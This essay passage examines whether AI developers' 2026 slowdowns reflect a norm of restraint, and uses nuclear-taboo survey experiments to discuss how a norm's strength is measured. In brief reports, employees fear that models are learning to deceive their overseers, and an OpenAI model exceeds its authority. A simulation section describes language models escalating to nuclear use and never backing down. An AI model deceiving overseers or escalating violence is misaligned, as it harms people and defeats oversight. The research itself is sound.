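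Work to put the accord into practice began on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These measures mainly provide assurance. They cover Google and Meta as well as the companies that had already slowed down, and a government deadline makes it awkward for any one company not to comply. They may also prepare the way for a law, since officials will learn what auditors can check. But the accord is voluntary, and its first deadlines concern teams, auditors and controls rather than the speed of development, so an auditor could certify that a company has excellent controls while it trains its next model as fast as it can. Trump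 had also rejected the case for a slowdown only two weeks before signing the accord.

### Google, Meta and Moonshot

Google did not visibly slow down after Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September a Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Releases are an imperfect guide to whether Google slowed its training, because it must have started these models some time earlier.

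Meta appears to have gone in the opposite direction. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in August. OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own work, but no comparable delay at Google or Meta has come to light, so the claim that the industry slowed down in the autumn of 2026 is too broad.

The Chinese developer Moonshot is a harder test of whether restraint can spread. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

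Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points, and Moonshot gave up 9.5 of them, about a sixth. It then published the model's weights on 4 November, so anyone could download a system far better at hacking than its predecessor. Test scores are an imperfect measure of danger, and the lost skills might include some of the most harmful ones, but the figures are not evidence of great restraint.

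The method made sense for a company that publishes weights. A filter on an online service is useless once people run the model on their own computers, whereas a model cannot readily reproduce material it was never trained on. Someone with enough skill could still train it on the missing material. Moonshot's decision is evidence that at least one Chinese developer expects people to disapprove of a model that helps hackers, or sees some advantage in showing concern. It does not show that Moonshot would withhold a model for that reason, and Moonshot did not promise to when it published this one.

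### Anthropic's delays and the second essay

Warnings from inside the industry continued into November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes employees who feared that the newest models were becoming too powerful to control and learning to trick their human overseers. On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which proposed five principles for legislation and disclosed what Anthropic was already doing.

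News reports ran some of these measures together. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for instance, treated the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. In fact they delay the pretraining of a later one, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic took four separate steps:

| Measure | What it holds back | Anthropic's reason | What continues |
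|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model, from November to January or later | Better protection of the weights and better alignment | Smaller research projects |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse are not yet good enough | Sales of models already released |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by staff | More testing and stronger monitoring | Restricted use |
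| 14-day wait | Using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Time to study the new model | Safety, security and alignment work |

The essay presents the waiting period, which applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier, as an experiment. Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The fixed number of days sets a clearer limit on recursive self-improvement than existed before, but Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches argues that the exemption for safety work lets the company set its own limit.

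Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was counting the time lost to competitors on one training run. Lifland, whose organisation, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress, instead estimated how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities if the company's other research carried on. His median estimate was only two or three days, though he says his model probably understates this a little.

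By the same model, the less publicised 14-day wait would matter more. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time that AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland says these figures are very uncertain, and he favours a much longer slowdown.

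Anthropic had already mentioned the training delay in a share-sale document filed on 26 October, so employees who spoke out in late November could not have caused it. The earlier petition and Coxon's resignation may have contributed to it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. These moves would take some effort to reverse, so they are better evidence of commitment than a postponed start date alone.

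The essay relies most on law. Anthropic could delay a training run on its own, but it could not make Google wait 60 days before using a new model in research. Amodei's principles would require every leading company to wait in this way and would let officials block training that lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's own measures are partly meant to show that the rules are workable, and they also support its image of itself as the careful developer. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

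A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own statement. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. This was another appeal for assurance through shared rules. It strengthened the expectation that developers should accept limits, but a limit on a future superintelligence doesn't restrict what OpenAI does today.

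### Liability, the share sale and a comfortable lead

Fear of liability explains OpenAI's conduct better than Anthropic's. OpenAI paused training and tightened security after an incident that harmed an outside company, and then withheld a model that exceeded the limits on its authority. A lawyer might have recommended both decisions. Anthropic said that no actual or suspected incident prompted its training delay. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with safety laws. A company that mainly feared lawsuits would be more likely to ask for immunity in exchange for regulation.

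Tech Trenches argues that the share sale mattered more. Anthropic disclosed the training delay to investors as a business risk before its shares began trading on 19 November, then presented it to the public 11 days later as leadership on safety. The company kept releasing the products that brought in money: Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the second essay, although funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the stock that day anyway.

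That sequence fits a company that chose to delay what customers would miss least. It fits less well with Anthropic having invented the delay to sell shares, since the company disclosed the delay in the risk section of a long legal document before the sale and publicised it afterwards. Misleading investors in such a document carries legal penalties, so Anthropic very likely did postpone something. Only the company knows how firm the original date was.

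A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, raised another possibility. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been ready to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would expose it. In this argument, employees provide assurance that the pause is genuine, as well as pressure for restraint. The embedded evaluators could also provide that assurance if Anthropic let them see its training schedule.

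A comfortable lead is the most plausible rival explanation. Alberto argues that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's advantage. Amodei had put the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, so a six-week delay would use up only part of it. But Anthropic had no comparable lead over its nearest rival. Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 in November. The delay therefore posed little risk with respect to China but could have cost Anthropic significant ground to OpenAI, though OpenAI's own delays may have given Anthropic some comfort.

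None of these motives would prevent a norm from forming. Soviet propagandists helped make the bomb unacceptable even though they wanted to neutralise an American advantage. If customers, officials and recruits come to expect a leading developer to wait before using a new model in research, a company may find it hard to stop waiting even after its original reasons have gone. Anthropic has said that it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its safeguards in January. If Google or OpenAI has pulled ahead by then, another six weeks of delay will hurt Anthropic's position more than the first six did.

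## Measuring a norm's strength with experiments

A norm's strength is how much benefit, pressure or conflicting duty it can withstand before people break it, so researchers can measure it only when people have a reason to break the norm. Ordinary opinion polls don't give people such a reason, so they can't distinguish firm support from weak support. Of the Americans who told pollsters that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe, some might stand by that answer whatever happened, while others might drop it on hearing that China was a year from succeeding.

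Survey experiments can distinguish strong norms from weak ones. Researchers write several versions of a story, which differ in what people lose by keeping to the norm, and give each version to a randomly chosen group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any large difference in their answers comes from the stories. If support for breaking the norm rises sharply as people lose more by keeping it, the norm is weak. Schwartz (2024), in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, defends this kind of test with the example of the American norm against torture. The norm was easy to keep while torture seemed to offer the country nothing, but it failed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when torture seemed useful.

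### Raising the price of nuclear restraint

One influential experiment, Press, Sagan and Valentino's *Atomic Aversion* (2013), varied how well a conventional strike worked compared with a nuclear one. Americans read that al-Qaeda was building an atomic bomb in a laboratory in Syria, and that the United States could attack the laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version.

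Daryl Press summarised the answers in Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to work, people preferred the conventional one by about four to one. When the nuclear strike had even a slight advantage, at least half supported it. Most people therefore had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but many would set it aside for a better chance of destroying the target. Those who still objected seemed mainly to fear a precedent that could lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies, whereas a true taboo would rule out weighing consequences in this way.

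In 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a harder choice by describing a ground war against Iran that put the president in a position like Truman's in 1945. About 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save about 20,000 American soldiers.

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, varied the number of deaths in that story. They surveyed 2,957 American adults online in the autumn of 2024. Participants read that the United States would win the war anyway, but that continuing it would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 Americans. Another version mentioned no troop losses, only political tension and public opposition at home. In nearly every version, a nuclear strike would prevent all further American losses but kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians.

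People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected American losses rose. Support for the larger strike was significant even when it would save only 100 soldiers and kill 20,000 civilians for each one. People differed in how many American losses it took to change their minds, so opposition did not disappear at any single number.

An experiment's measure of a norm's strength can also depend on how researchers describe the harm that breaking the norm would prevent. Some participants read that the strike would reduce American losses from 20,000 to 12,000, and others that it would reduce them from 8,000 to none. The strike would save 8,000 soldiers either way, but support was lower in the first case. Slovic and colleagues had predicted this from a well-known finding about risk, that each additional life tends to matter less to people as the total grows.

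The alternatives people are offered can also affect their choices. Later in the survey, participants chose again among the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 and the strike that would kill two million. Slovic and colleagues warn that people who are appalled by a nuclear strike may support it as a "lesser evil" once they see a far deadlier one beside it. An executive could try to use the same effect on a nervous board by proposing two dangerous projects and then withdrawing the worse one.

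### Isolating the weapon

In all these stories the nuclear option differs from the alternative in several ways at once, since it may be more effective, kill more people and set a precedent. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) examines how much the type of weapon matters in itself.

In January 2023, researchers asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the US military was considering an attack on a factory that made weapons for enemy warships. The possible strikes varied in four ways: the country hit (China or Russia), the weapon (nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional or cyber), the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Participants saw ten pairs of strikes. For each pair, they rated both strikes from 1 (strong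 disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), then said which one they would choose.

This design is called a conjoint experiment. A computer picked each feature at random and independently of the others, which gave 72 possible strikes. A nuclear strike was therefore as likely as a conventional one to kill only "some" people, or to have a 95% chance of success. Over about 20,000 ratings, the other features balance out, so any gap between the average ratings of nuclear and conventional strikes comes from the weapon. If the nuclear strikes had always been the deadliest, nobody could have separated dislike of nuclear weapons from dislike of killing.

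The ratings changed as follows:

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
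| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

A conventional strike on Russia with a 65% chance of success and "some" deaths had an average rating of about 2.84. Making the strike nuclear lowered the rating to about 1.93, a drop five times as large as the gain from a higher chance of success. When participants had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65% chance, 76% chose the non-nuclear strike. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* notes that the non-nuclear strike was seven times as likely to fail.

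The experiment also shows why researchers should not simply ask people what matters to them, since people are evidently not reliable judges of their own priorities. Afterwards, 71% of participants said the number of deaths had been very important to their decisions, and 58% said the same about the type of weapon. Yet their ratings fell further when a conventional strike became nuclear than when "some" deaths became "a massive amount". A different range of death tolls might have reversed that order, so the experiment does not settle which matters more in general.

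A better chance of success also raised the ratings of the forbidden weapons less. It added 0.27 to the rating of a conventional strike, but about 0.15 for a nuclear strike and 0.09 for a biological one. This resembles a weak form of taboo, in which people partly discount the benefits of a breach without ignoring them. No weapon was completely off limits, though, and participants chose the nuclear strike in about a third of the pairs that included one.

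However, the word "nuclear" may bring to mind more than a norm, such as radiation, ruined cities or the start of a world war, even when the story gives the same number of deaths. Allison and colleagues tried to rule out fear of retaliation by asking whether China would respond with a significant counterattack. A large majority expected one whatever the weapon, including 87.1% after a conventional attack and 87.6% after a chemical one. But the researchers did not ask how bad the counterattack would be, so people who expected retaliation for any strike could still have feared nuclear retaliation far more.

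Participants were at least as willing to approve of cyberattacks as of conventional ones, so a norm against building AI that is good at hacking cannot rely on the kind of public revulsion that nuclear and chemical weapons provoke. The Irregular Warfare Initiative suggests that this could change if AI-enabled attacks caused widespread infrastructure failures or physical harm. Until then, disapproval would have to come mainly from experts, officials and other developers.

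### Why the nuclear findings conflict

The two nuclear experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, a nuclear strike's greater effectiveness won over about half the public, and in the other, three-quarters still rejected it. Their designs differ in several ways:

| | *Atomic Aversion* | Allison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Al-Qaeda | China or Russia |
| Target | A laboratory building an atomic bomb | A factory supplying warships |
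| Choice | One nuclear and one conventional strike | Random pairs drawn from six types of weapon |
| Nuclear strike's advantage | 0, 20 or 45 percentage points | 30 points in the comparison above |
| Result | At least half supported the nuclear strike when it had an advantage | 76% chose the non-nuclear strike |

The size of the advantage cannot explain the difference, since a 30-point advantage falls between the two that Press, Sagan and Valentino tested. The consequences of failure probably explain more. A failed strike on the laboratory might let terrorists get an atomic bomb, while a failed strike on the factory would leave an enemy fighting Japan with some of its supplies. The risk of retaliation also differed, because China and Russia could respond with nuclear weapons and al-Qaeda could not. Allison and colleagues add that people may tolerate nuclear weapons less when they see several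 alternatives.

The studies can both be right. Americans are averse enough to nuclear weapons that they would forgo a moderate military advantage against a nuclear power, but not a similar advantage when a terrorist bomb is at stake, as one would expect if the aversion is a norm rather than a taboo.

Researchers also disagree about which weapon people dislike most. Smetana, in *The Lesser Evil?*, surveyed 2,350 Americans and Britons, who correctly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive than chemical ones. Research by Smetana and others nevertheless found greater aversion to chemical weapons, while Allison and colleagues found the reverse. Allison and colleagues suggest that people associate chemical weapons with "rogue" states, though their own story did not prompt that association. If so, people dislike a weapon partly because they don't want to resemble the governments that use it,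 and the strength of their aversion will depend on whether anyone mentions those governments.

### Opinions that people hide

These experiments assume that participants answer honestly. In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) distinguish sincere holders of a norm from insincere ones, who privately favour breaking it but fear disapproval if they say so. Both groups give the same answer when asked directly.

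A list experiment separates what people support from what they say they support. Suppose researchers show one random group four policies and ask how many each person supports, but not which ones. A second group sees the same four policies plus the use of chemical weapons. If the first group supports 2.00 policies on average and the second 2.25 (invented numbers), then about 25% support using chemical weapons, though nobody has had to admit it. If only 10% say so when the researchers ask a third group directly, the other 15% are hiding their view.

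The method encourages honest answers, but its estimates are less precise because people's opinions on the other four policies add noise. If the counts in this example typically varied by about one policy from person to person, an estimate of 25% from groups of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, compared with about two for a direct question to 1,000 people.

Blair and colleagues ran three list experiments and found that between 10% and 17% of Americans hid their views about chemical weapons. In a summary published by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), they estimated that about 10% of Americans openly support these weapons and another 15% or so hide their support. A direct poll would therefore suggest that nine in ten Americans reject them, when about three in four do.

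When people hide their support for breaking a norm, fewer people sincerely believe in the rule than a poll implies. But their silence is also a sign of the norm's strength. They keep quiet because they expect disapproval, and Bicchieri's definition of a norm rests partly on such expectations. Blair and colleagues contrast this silence with the First World War, when Germany openly admitted to using gas and argued that it was more humane than other weapons. The pressure to keep quiet can vanish quickly, however. They compare insincere supporters of a norm with people who pretend to support a dictatorship, whose true numbers become clear only when a revolution surprises everyone. A shock that led a few respected people to defend chemical weapons could show other hidden supporters that they were not alone.

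Schwartz reports, however, that the same research found no sign of people hiding their views about nuclear use. The high support in nuclear surveys is probably sincere, then, and people apparently feel little need to conceal it. Researchers could also run list experiments inside AI companies, where employees may privately want to go faster or slower than they think their colleagues would approve of.

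### From the public to leaders

Schwartz gives two reasons to survey members of the public even though they do not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or train AI models. First, public opinion constrains leaders. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which politicians changed their views after seeing poll results, and in which public opposition made military officers wary of recommending force. Second, leaders respond to changes in a story much as the public does. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer found that more than 98% of 162 experimental effects went in the same direction in both groups.

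The public and leaders can respond to an experiment in the same direction without holding the norm equally strongly. Suppose that having to sacrifice more to keep a norm makes both groups ten percentage points more willing to break it. If the public starts at 50% and leaders at 5%, then 60% of the public would be willing to break the norm, but only 15% of the leaders who make the decision. No leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945, although surveys regularly find large shares of the public willing to use them. Leaders may be more reluctant than the public because they would bear the responsibility, or they may never have had to sacrifice as much to keep the norm as the surveys describe.

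The scenarios are also simpler than real decisions. Participants are told exactly how many people will die and that the bomb will end the war. Nobody gave Truman such confident predictions. Participants also often have only two options. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery have criticised surveys that offer only a nuclear strike or a costly ground war, and Schwartz responded by also asking participants to choose between a strike and withdrawing every soldier. A leader who can delay, negotiate or withdraw may follow a norm that they would break in a survey.

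The gap is even wider for AI, because voters do not choose the executives of AI companies. A public survey measures the disapproval a developer might face from customers and politicians. To learn whether the developer itself would hold back, researchers would have to survey its executives and staff, ideally without their employer seeing the answers.

### When the price is another duty

In the Iran experiments, restraint means that soldiers die, so the norm already conflicts with a duty to protect. Tetlock's and Dolan's work implies that such a conflict should loosen a norm more than an ordinary drawback does. Slovic and colleagues came closest to testing this with a version in which restraint leads to political tension at home, an ordinary drawback, instead of troop losses. As they had predicted, support for the bomb was lower in that version than when 100 soldiers would die. This supports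 the theory only weakly, because the researchers could not make the two harms equally large, and people may simply have thought that 100 deaths were worse than some political trouble.

Defending an ally is another such duty. Allison and colleagues cannot measure its effect because every participant in their survey was helping Japan. *Under the Umbrella* (2022), an earlier study by Allison, Herzog and Ko, looked at nuclear crises involving America's allies. Allison and colleagues cite it as evidence that Americans are reluctant to kill even North Korean civilians. They also group it with the experiments in which the enemy had nuclear weapons, where support for a nuclear strike was lower. In such a crisis, the duty to the ally has to outweigh both the norm and people's fear for their own country.

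Schwartz varied who broke the norm. In 2021 about 800 Americans read that a nuclear strike had destroyed an Islamic State atomic weapons laboratory and unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. The attacker was the United States, France, Russia or Pakistan:

| Country that used the weapon | Americans who approved |
|---|---|
| United States | 53.8% |
| France | 54.3% |
| Pakistan | about 44% |
| Russia | about 40% |

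Schwartz expected Americans to judge a nuclear strike by an ally more harshly than one by their own country, but they judged the two alike. They judged the same strike more harshly when Russia or Pakistan carried it out. Schwartz found a similar gap for conventional strikes in another experiment, so Americans seem to disapprove more of any use of force by countries they distrust. Without that comparison, readers could have mistaken this general distrust for a nuclear norm that people enforce only against outsiders.

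Michael Horowitz tested a close version of the adversary argument in two survey experiments on autonomous weapons, reported in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Earlier polls had found that most Americans opposed these weapons, but had asked about them in isolation. Horowitz found that Americans were significantly more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. Much of the opposition in the earlier polls was therefore conditional. Few people had seen such weapons in use at the time, and opinions about an unfamiliar technology can shift easily.

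### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used AI models in place of human participants. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both models chose an action from a list ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. They also announced what they intended to do, but did not have to do it.

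At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76% at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland or went further. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
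| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The list included eight ways to back down, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The written reasoning for the moves mostly treated tactical nuclear weapons as one more military tool. Payne concludes that the taboo against any nuclear use did little to restrain the models, although they seldom went as far as all-out war.

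GPT-5.2's results resemble those of an experiment that increases how much a player stands to lose by showing restraint. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, when holding back could mean certain defeat, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Even then, it limited its strikes to military targets, and it reached all-out war only because the simulation twice replaced its choice with a more violent one. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made restraint the model's default but not an absolute rule, though he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details.

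These results are striking, but they come from only 21 games. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. In 86% of the games, random accidents made an action more violent than the model had chosen, and the other side could not know that they were accidents. The games also had winners, and in some scenarios the players were told that an opportunity might not come again. A model that plays such a game to win may advise a real government differently.

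The study also had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more restrained. However, Payne cites earlier research in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The simulation is a poor test of the nuclear taboo among people for a more basic reason. Human leaders hold back partly because they expect allies, voters and colleagues to condemn them, and the models faced no such audience. But the games do give governments a reason to test how any AI system that advises on military decisions behaves under deadlines and when facing defeat, before assuming that it shares a human adviser's inhibitions.

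### A survey on dangerous AI

The imaginary developer from the discussion of taboos, which could train a model that might help an amateur make a pathogen, can serve as the story for an experiment on AI. A two-by-two design varies two things. The company's reason for training the model is either profit or national defence, and intelligence agencies report either that a hostile state is building a similar model or that none is. This makes four versions, and each participant reads one and says whether the company should go ahead. Suppose that 500 people read each version, and that these shares approve:

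| Company's reason | No adversary is building it | An adversary is building it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 20% | 28% |
| Defence | 30% | 54% |

All the numbers in this example are invented. From the top left to the bottom right, approval rises by 34 percentage points. It would be a mistake to credit the whole rise to the competing duty, because part of it appears even when the two parts of the story do not fit together:

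- The adversary alone adds 8 points (28 − 20), although the company only wants profit.
- The defence reason alone adds 10 points (30 − 20), although no adversary is building the model.
- Together they add a further 16 points (34 − 8 − 10).

Statisticians call the 16 points an interaction. It is the best measure of the competing duty in this table, because a duty to defend people against an adversary's model applies fully only when there is such an adversary and the company is acting for defence. If the interaction were zero, people would be responding separately to a frightening rival and a patriotic motive, and the idea of a conflict between duties would not help explain their responses.

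But the table still cannot show how much of the norm gave way. People may approve of almost any project more readily when it serves national defence, just as Schwartz's participants disapproved of any Russian strike. The survey therefore needs a comparison like the conventional weapons in the nuclear experiments. Four more groups could read the same stories about a harmless model, such as one that forecasts the weather for farmers or, in the defence versions, for the navy. The gap in approval between the harmless model and the dangerous one is the penalty that people impose for breaking the norm:

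| Version | Harmless model | Dangerous model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, no adversary | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Profit, adversary | 72% | 28% | 44 points |
| Defence, no adversary | 78% | 30% | 48 points |
| Defence, adversary | 85% | 54% | 31 points |

The penalty falls from 50 points to 31, so the adversary and the defence reason together weaken the norm considerably, by 19 points or 38%, but leave most of its force. The adversary alone accounts for 6 of those points, the defence reason alone for 2, and the combination for 11. The other 15 points of the original rise come from greater approval of any project in those circumstances. The penalty may have shrunk less than these figures suggest, because approval that is already at 85% has little room to rise.

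Measuring a combined effect takes many participants. With 500 people per version, the 16-point effect in the first table has a margin of error of about 8 points. The 11-point effect in the second has a margin of about 11, so chance could explain nearly all of it. The second margin is larger because the calculation uses eight uncertain percentages instead of four. With 1,000 people per version, or 8,000 in all, it falls to about 8.

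Some participants will doubt the story when it says no adversary is building the model, so the survey should ask how likely they think it is that one is. It should also ask whether they expect other developers to hold back and whether they think most people would condemn the company, since a norm depends on both expectations. Researchers could look for the norm's breaking point by varying the adversary's chance of success from 10% to 90% and seeing when more than half of participants approve of the dangerous model.

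A final question could distinguish overriding the norm from eroding it. Participants would read that the first company trained its model and that a second company, facing no adversary, now wants to do the same for profit. A control group would read only about the second company. If participants who read about the first breach condemn the second company less than the control group does, the norm has begun to erode. If both groups condemn it equally, the first breach has left the norm intact.

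## Judging a norm's strength from what developers do

Developers' conduct could be better evidence of a norm's strength than survey answers about an imaginary company, because real developers give up revenue, time or contracts when they hold back. But their compliance shows that a norm is strong only when they had something to gain by breaking it.

### What an act of restraint reveals

Suppose a developer keeps a norm at a cost, C, such as lost sales. Keeping it may also bring benefits, B, that have nothing to do with the norm, such as avoiding lawsuits. If N is what the norm itself is worth to the developer, it will comply only when N + B is at least as large as C. So if it complies:

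N ≥ C − B

Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, because it works out what people value from what they give up.

Imagine that a developer withholds a model for three months and loses $300 million in profit. The least that the norm can be worth to it depends on the other benefits:

| Other benefits (B) | The norm is worth at least |
|---|---|
| $50 million | $250 million |
| $100 million | $200 million |
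| $300 million | $0 |
| $350 million | −$50 million, so nothing follows |

An outsider who knows only that B is between $50 million and $350 million has to allow for $350 million, and so can't treat this expensive restraint as evidence of a norm. Only the company knows what its lawyers advised, so outsiders are usually this uncertain about B, and they often have to guess the lost profit too.

Reputation is the hardest benefit to classify. If customers would leave because they disapprove of a dangerous release, their disapproval is part of how the norm works, so it belongs in N. But if new customers come because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive, that is free advertising and belongs in B.

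A breach puts an upper limit on the norm's strength rather than a lower one. Suppose the same developer later releases a model that would have cost it $500 million to withhold, when the other benefits of withholding it (B) were $100 million. The norm was then worth at most $400 million to the developer. If B was also $100 million the first time, and the norm did not change in between, N lies between $200 million and $400 million. Both calculations must use the costs the developer expected when it decided, which may be far from what it actually lost.

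A competing duty raises the floor on N. If the developer feels a duty of strength D to release the model to defenders, it will hold back only when N + B is at least C + D, so holding back implies that N ≥ C + D − B. With a D of $250 million, the floor in the example rises from $200 million to $450 million. But D counts only if the developer accepts the duty, because executives who don't believe the enemy exists sacrifice nothing by ignoring it. Someone who holds a taboo would reject this calculation, and no single sacrifice could prove that their N has no limit.

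### Legro's criteria and the Second World War

In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro judged norms by how specific they are, how long they have lasted and survived challenges, and how widely governments accept them. Outsiders can check these features without knowing anyone's motives.

He applied them to three limits on warfare from the years between the world wars. The strongest was the rule that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the people aboard to safety. A 1936 agreement spelled it out, and dozens of countries, including Germany, accepted it. The rule against gas came next, and the rule against bombing civilians was the weakest, because governments had never agreed on its terms. The rules' strength did not predict how well they held in the Second World War. The submarine rule collapsed within months, restraint in bombing between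 Britain and Germany lasted into 1940, and the two countries never used gas against each other on the battlefield.

Legro found that the organisational culture of each country's armed forces, meaning officers' shared beliefs about how to fight, predicted conduct better than the strength of the norm did. He traced these beliefs in sources such as prewar plans and exercises. The German navy saw submarines as weapons against trade and soon broke the rule on their use. British naval officers saw them mainly as support for the battle fleet and kept to the rule longer. Gas did not suit the German army's preference for fast attacks. Fear of retaliation also helps explain the restraint over gas, and a single war provides few cases. Still, the quick collapse of the submarine rule is strong evidence that a clear and widely accepted norm can fail.

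The norm against releasing dangerous AI models does poorly on specificity, the first of Legro's criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve companies. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and their policies often used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The norm is nearly eight years old, but its first version broke down within months of GPT-2.

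The norm against building or releasing dangerous AI is widely accepted, at least on paper. In Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies, three of them Chinese, promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

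Legro's finding about culture is a reason to examine who can stop a launch at each developer and what earns a promotion there. Outsiders can see some of this. Stelling and colleagues looked for a senior executive in charge of risk and found that only Anthropic described such a post in detail. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the top executives' agreement. A written rule is probably a poor guide to what a company will do when the people who want to launch a model also make the final decision on its safety.

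### How people respond to a breach

Scholars still disagree about how to measure a norm's strength. Some look at laws and institutions, some at compliance, and some at how widely people endorse the norm. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that they have often reached competing conclusions. Counting breaches is especially misleading because a norm can survive many of them. How violators explain themselves and whether others punish them are more useful evidence.

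Someone who hides a breach of a norm expects disapproval. On 3 September 1939 a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning. Germany denied it and blamed Britain, and the navy falsified the submarine's log. In August 1940 Germany openly declared a total blockade of the British Isles, in which it would sink ships on sight. The rule against submarines sinking civilian ships without warning was weaker by then than in 1939, when German officials still thought they needed to lie about breaking it.

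Claiming an exception to a norm also leaves it intact. The International Court of Justice reasoned in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule. Open rejection is more serious. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues found in *International Norm Disputes* (2023) that norms are likely to weaken when challengers dispute their core claims, but stay robust when people dispute only how to apply them, as long as that dispute does not become permanent.

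By this test, a developer that insists its safeguards are adequate does little damage to the release norm, even if it is wrong, because it still accepts that a dangerous model needs safeguards. A developer that says the danger is imaginary challenges the norm itself. The Future of Life Institute reports that the leaders of Mistral, a French developer, consistently play down the gravest risks and sometimes dismiss them.

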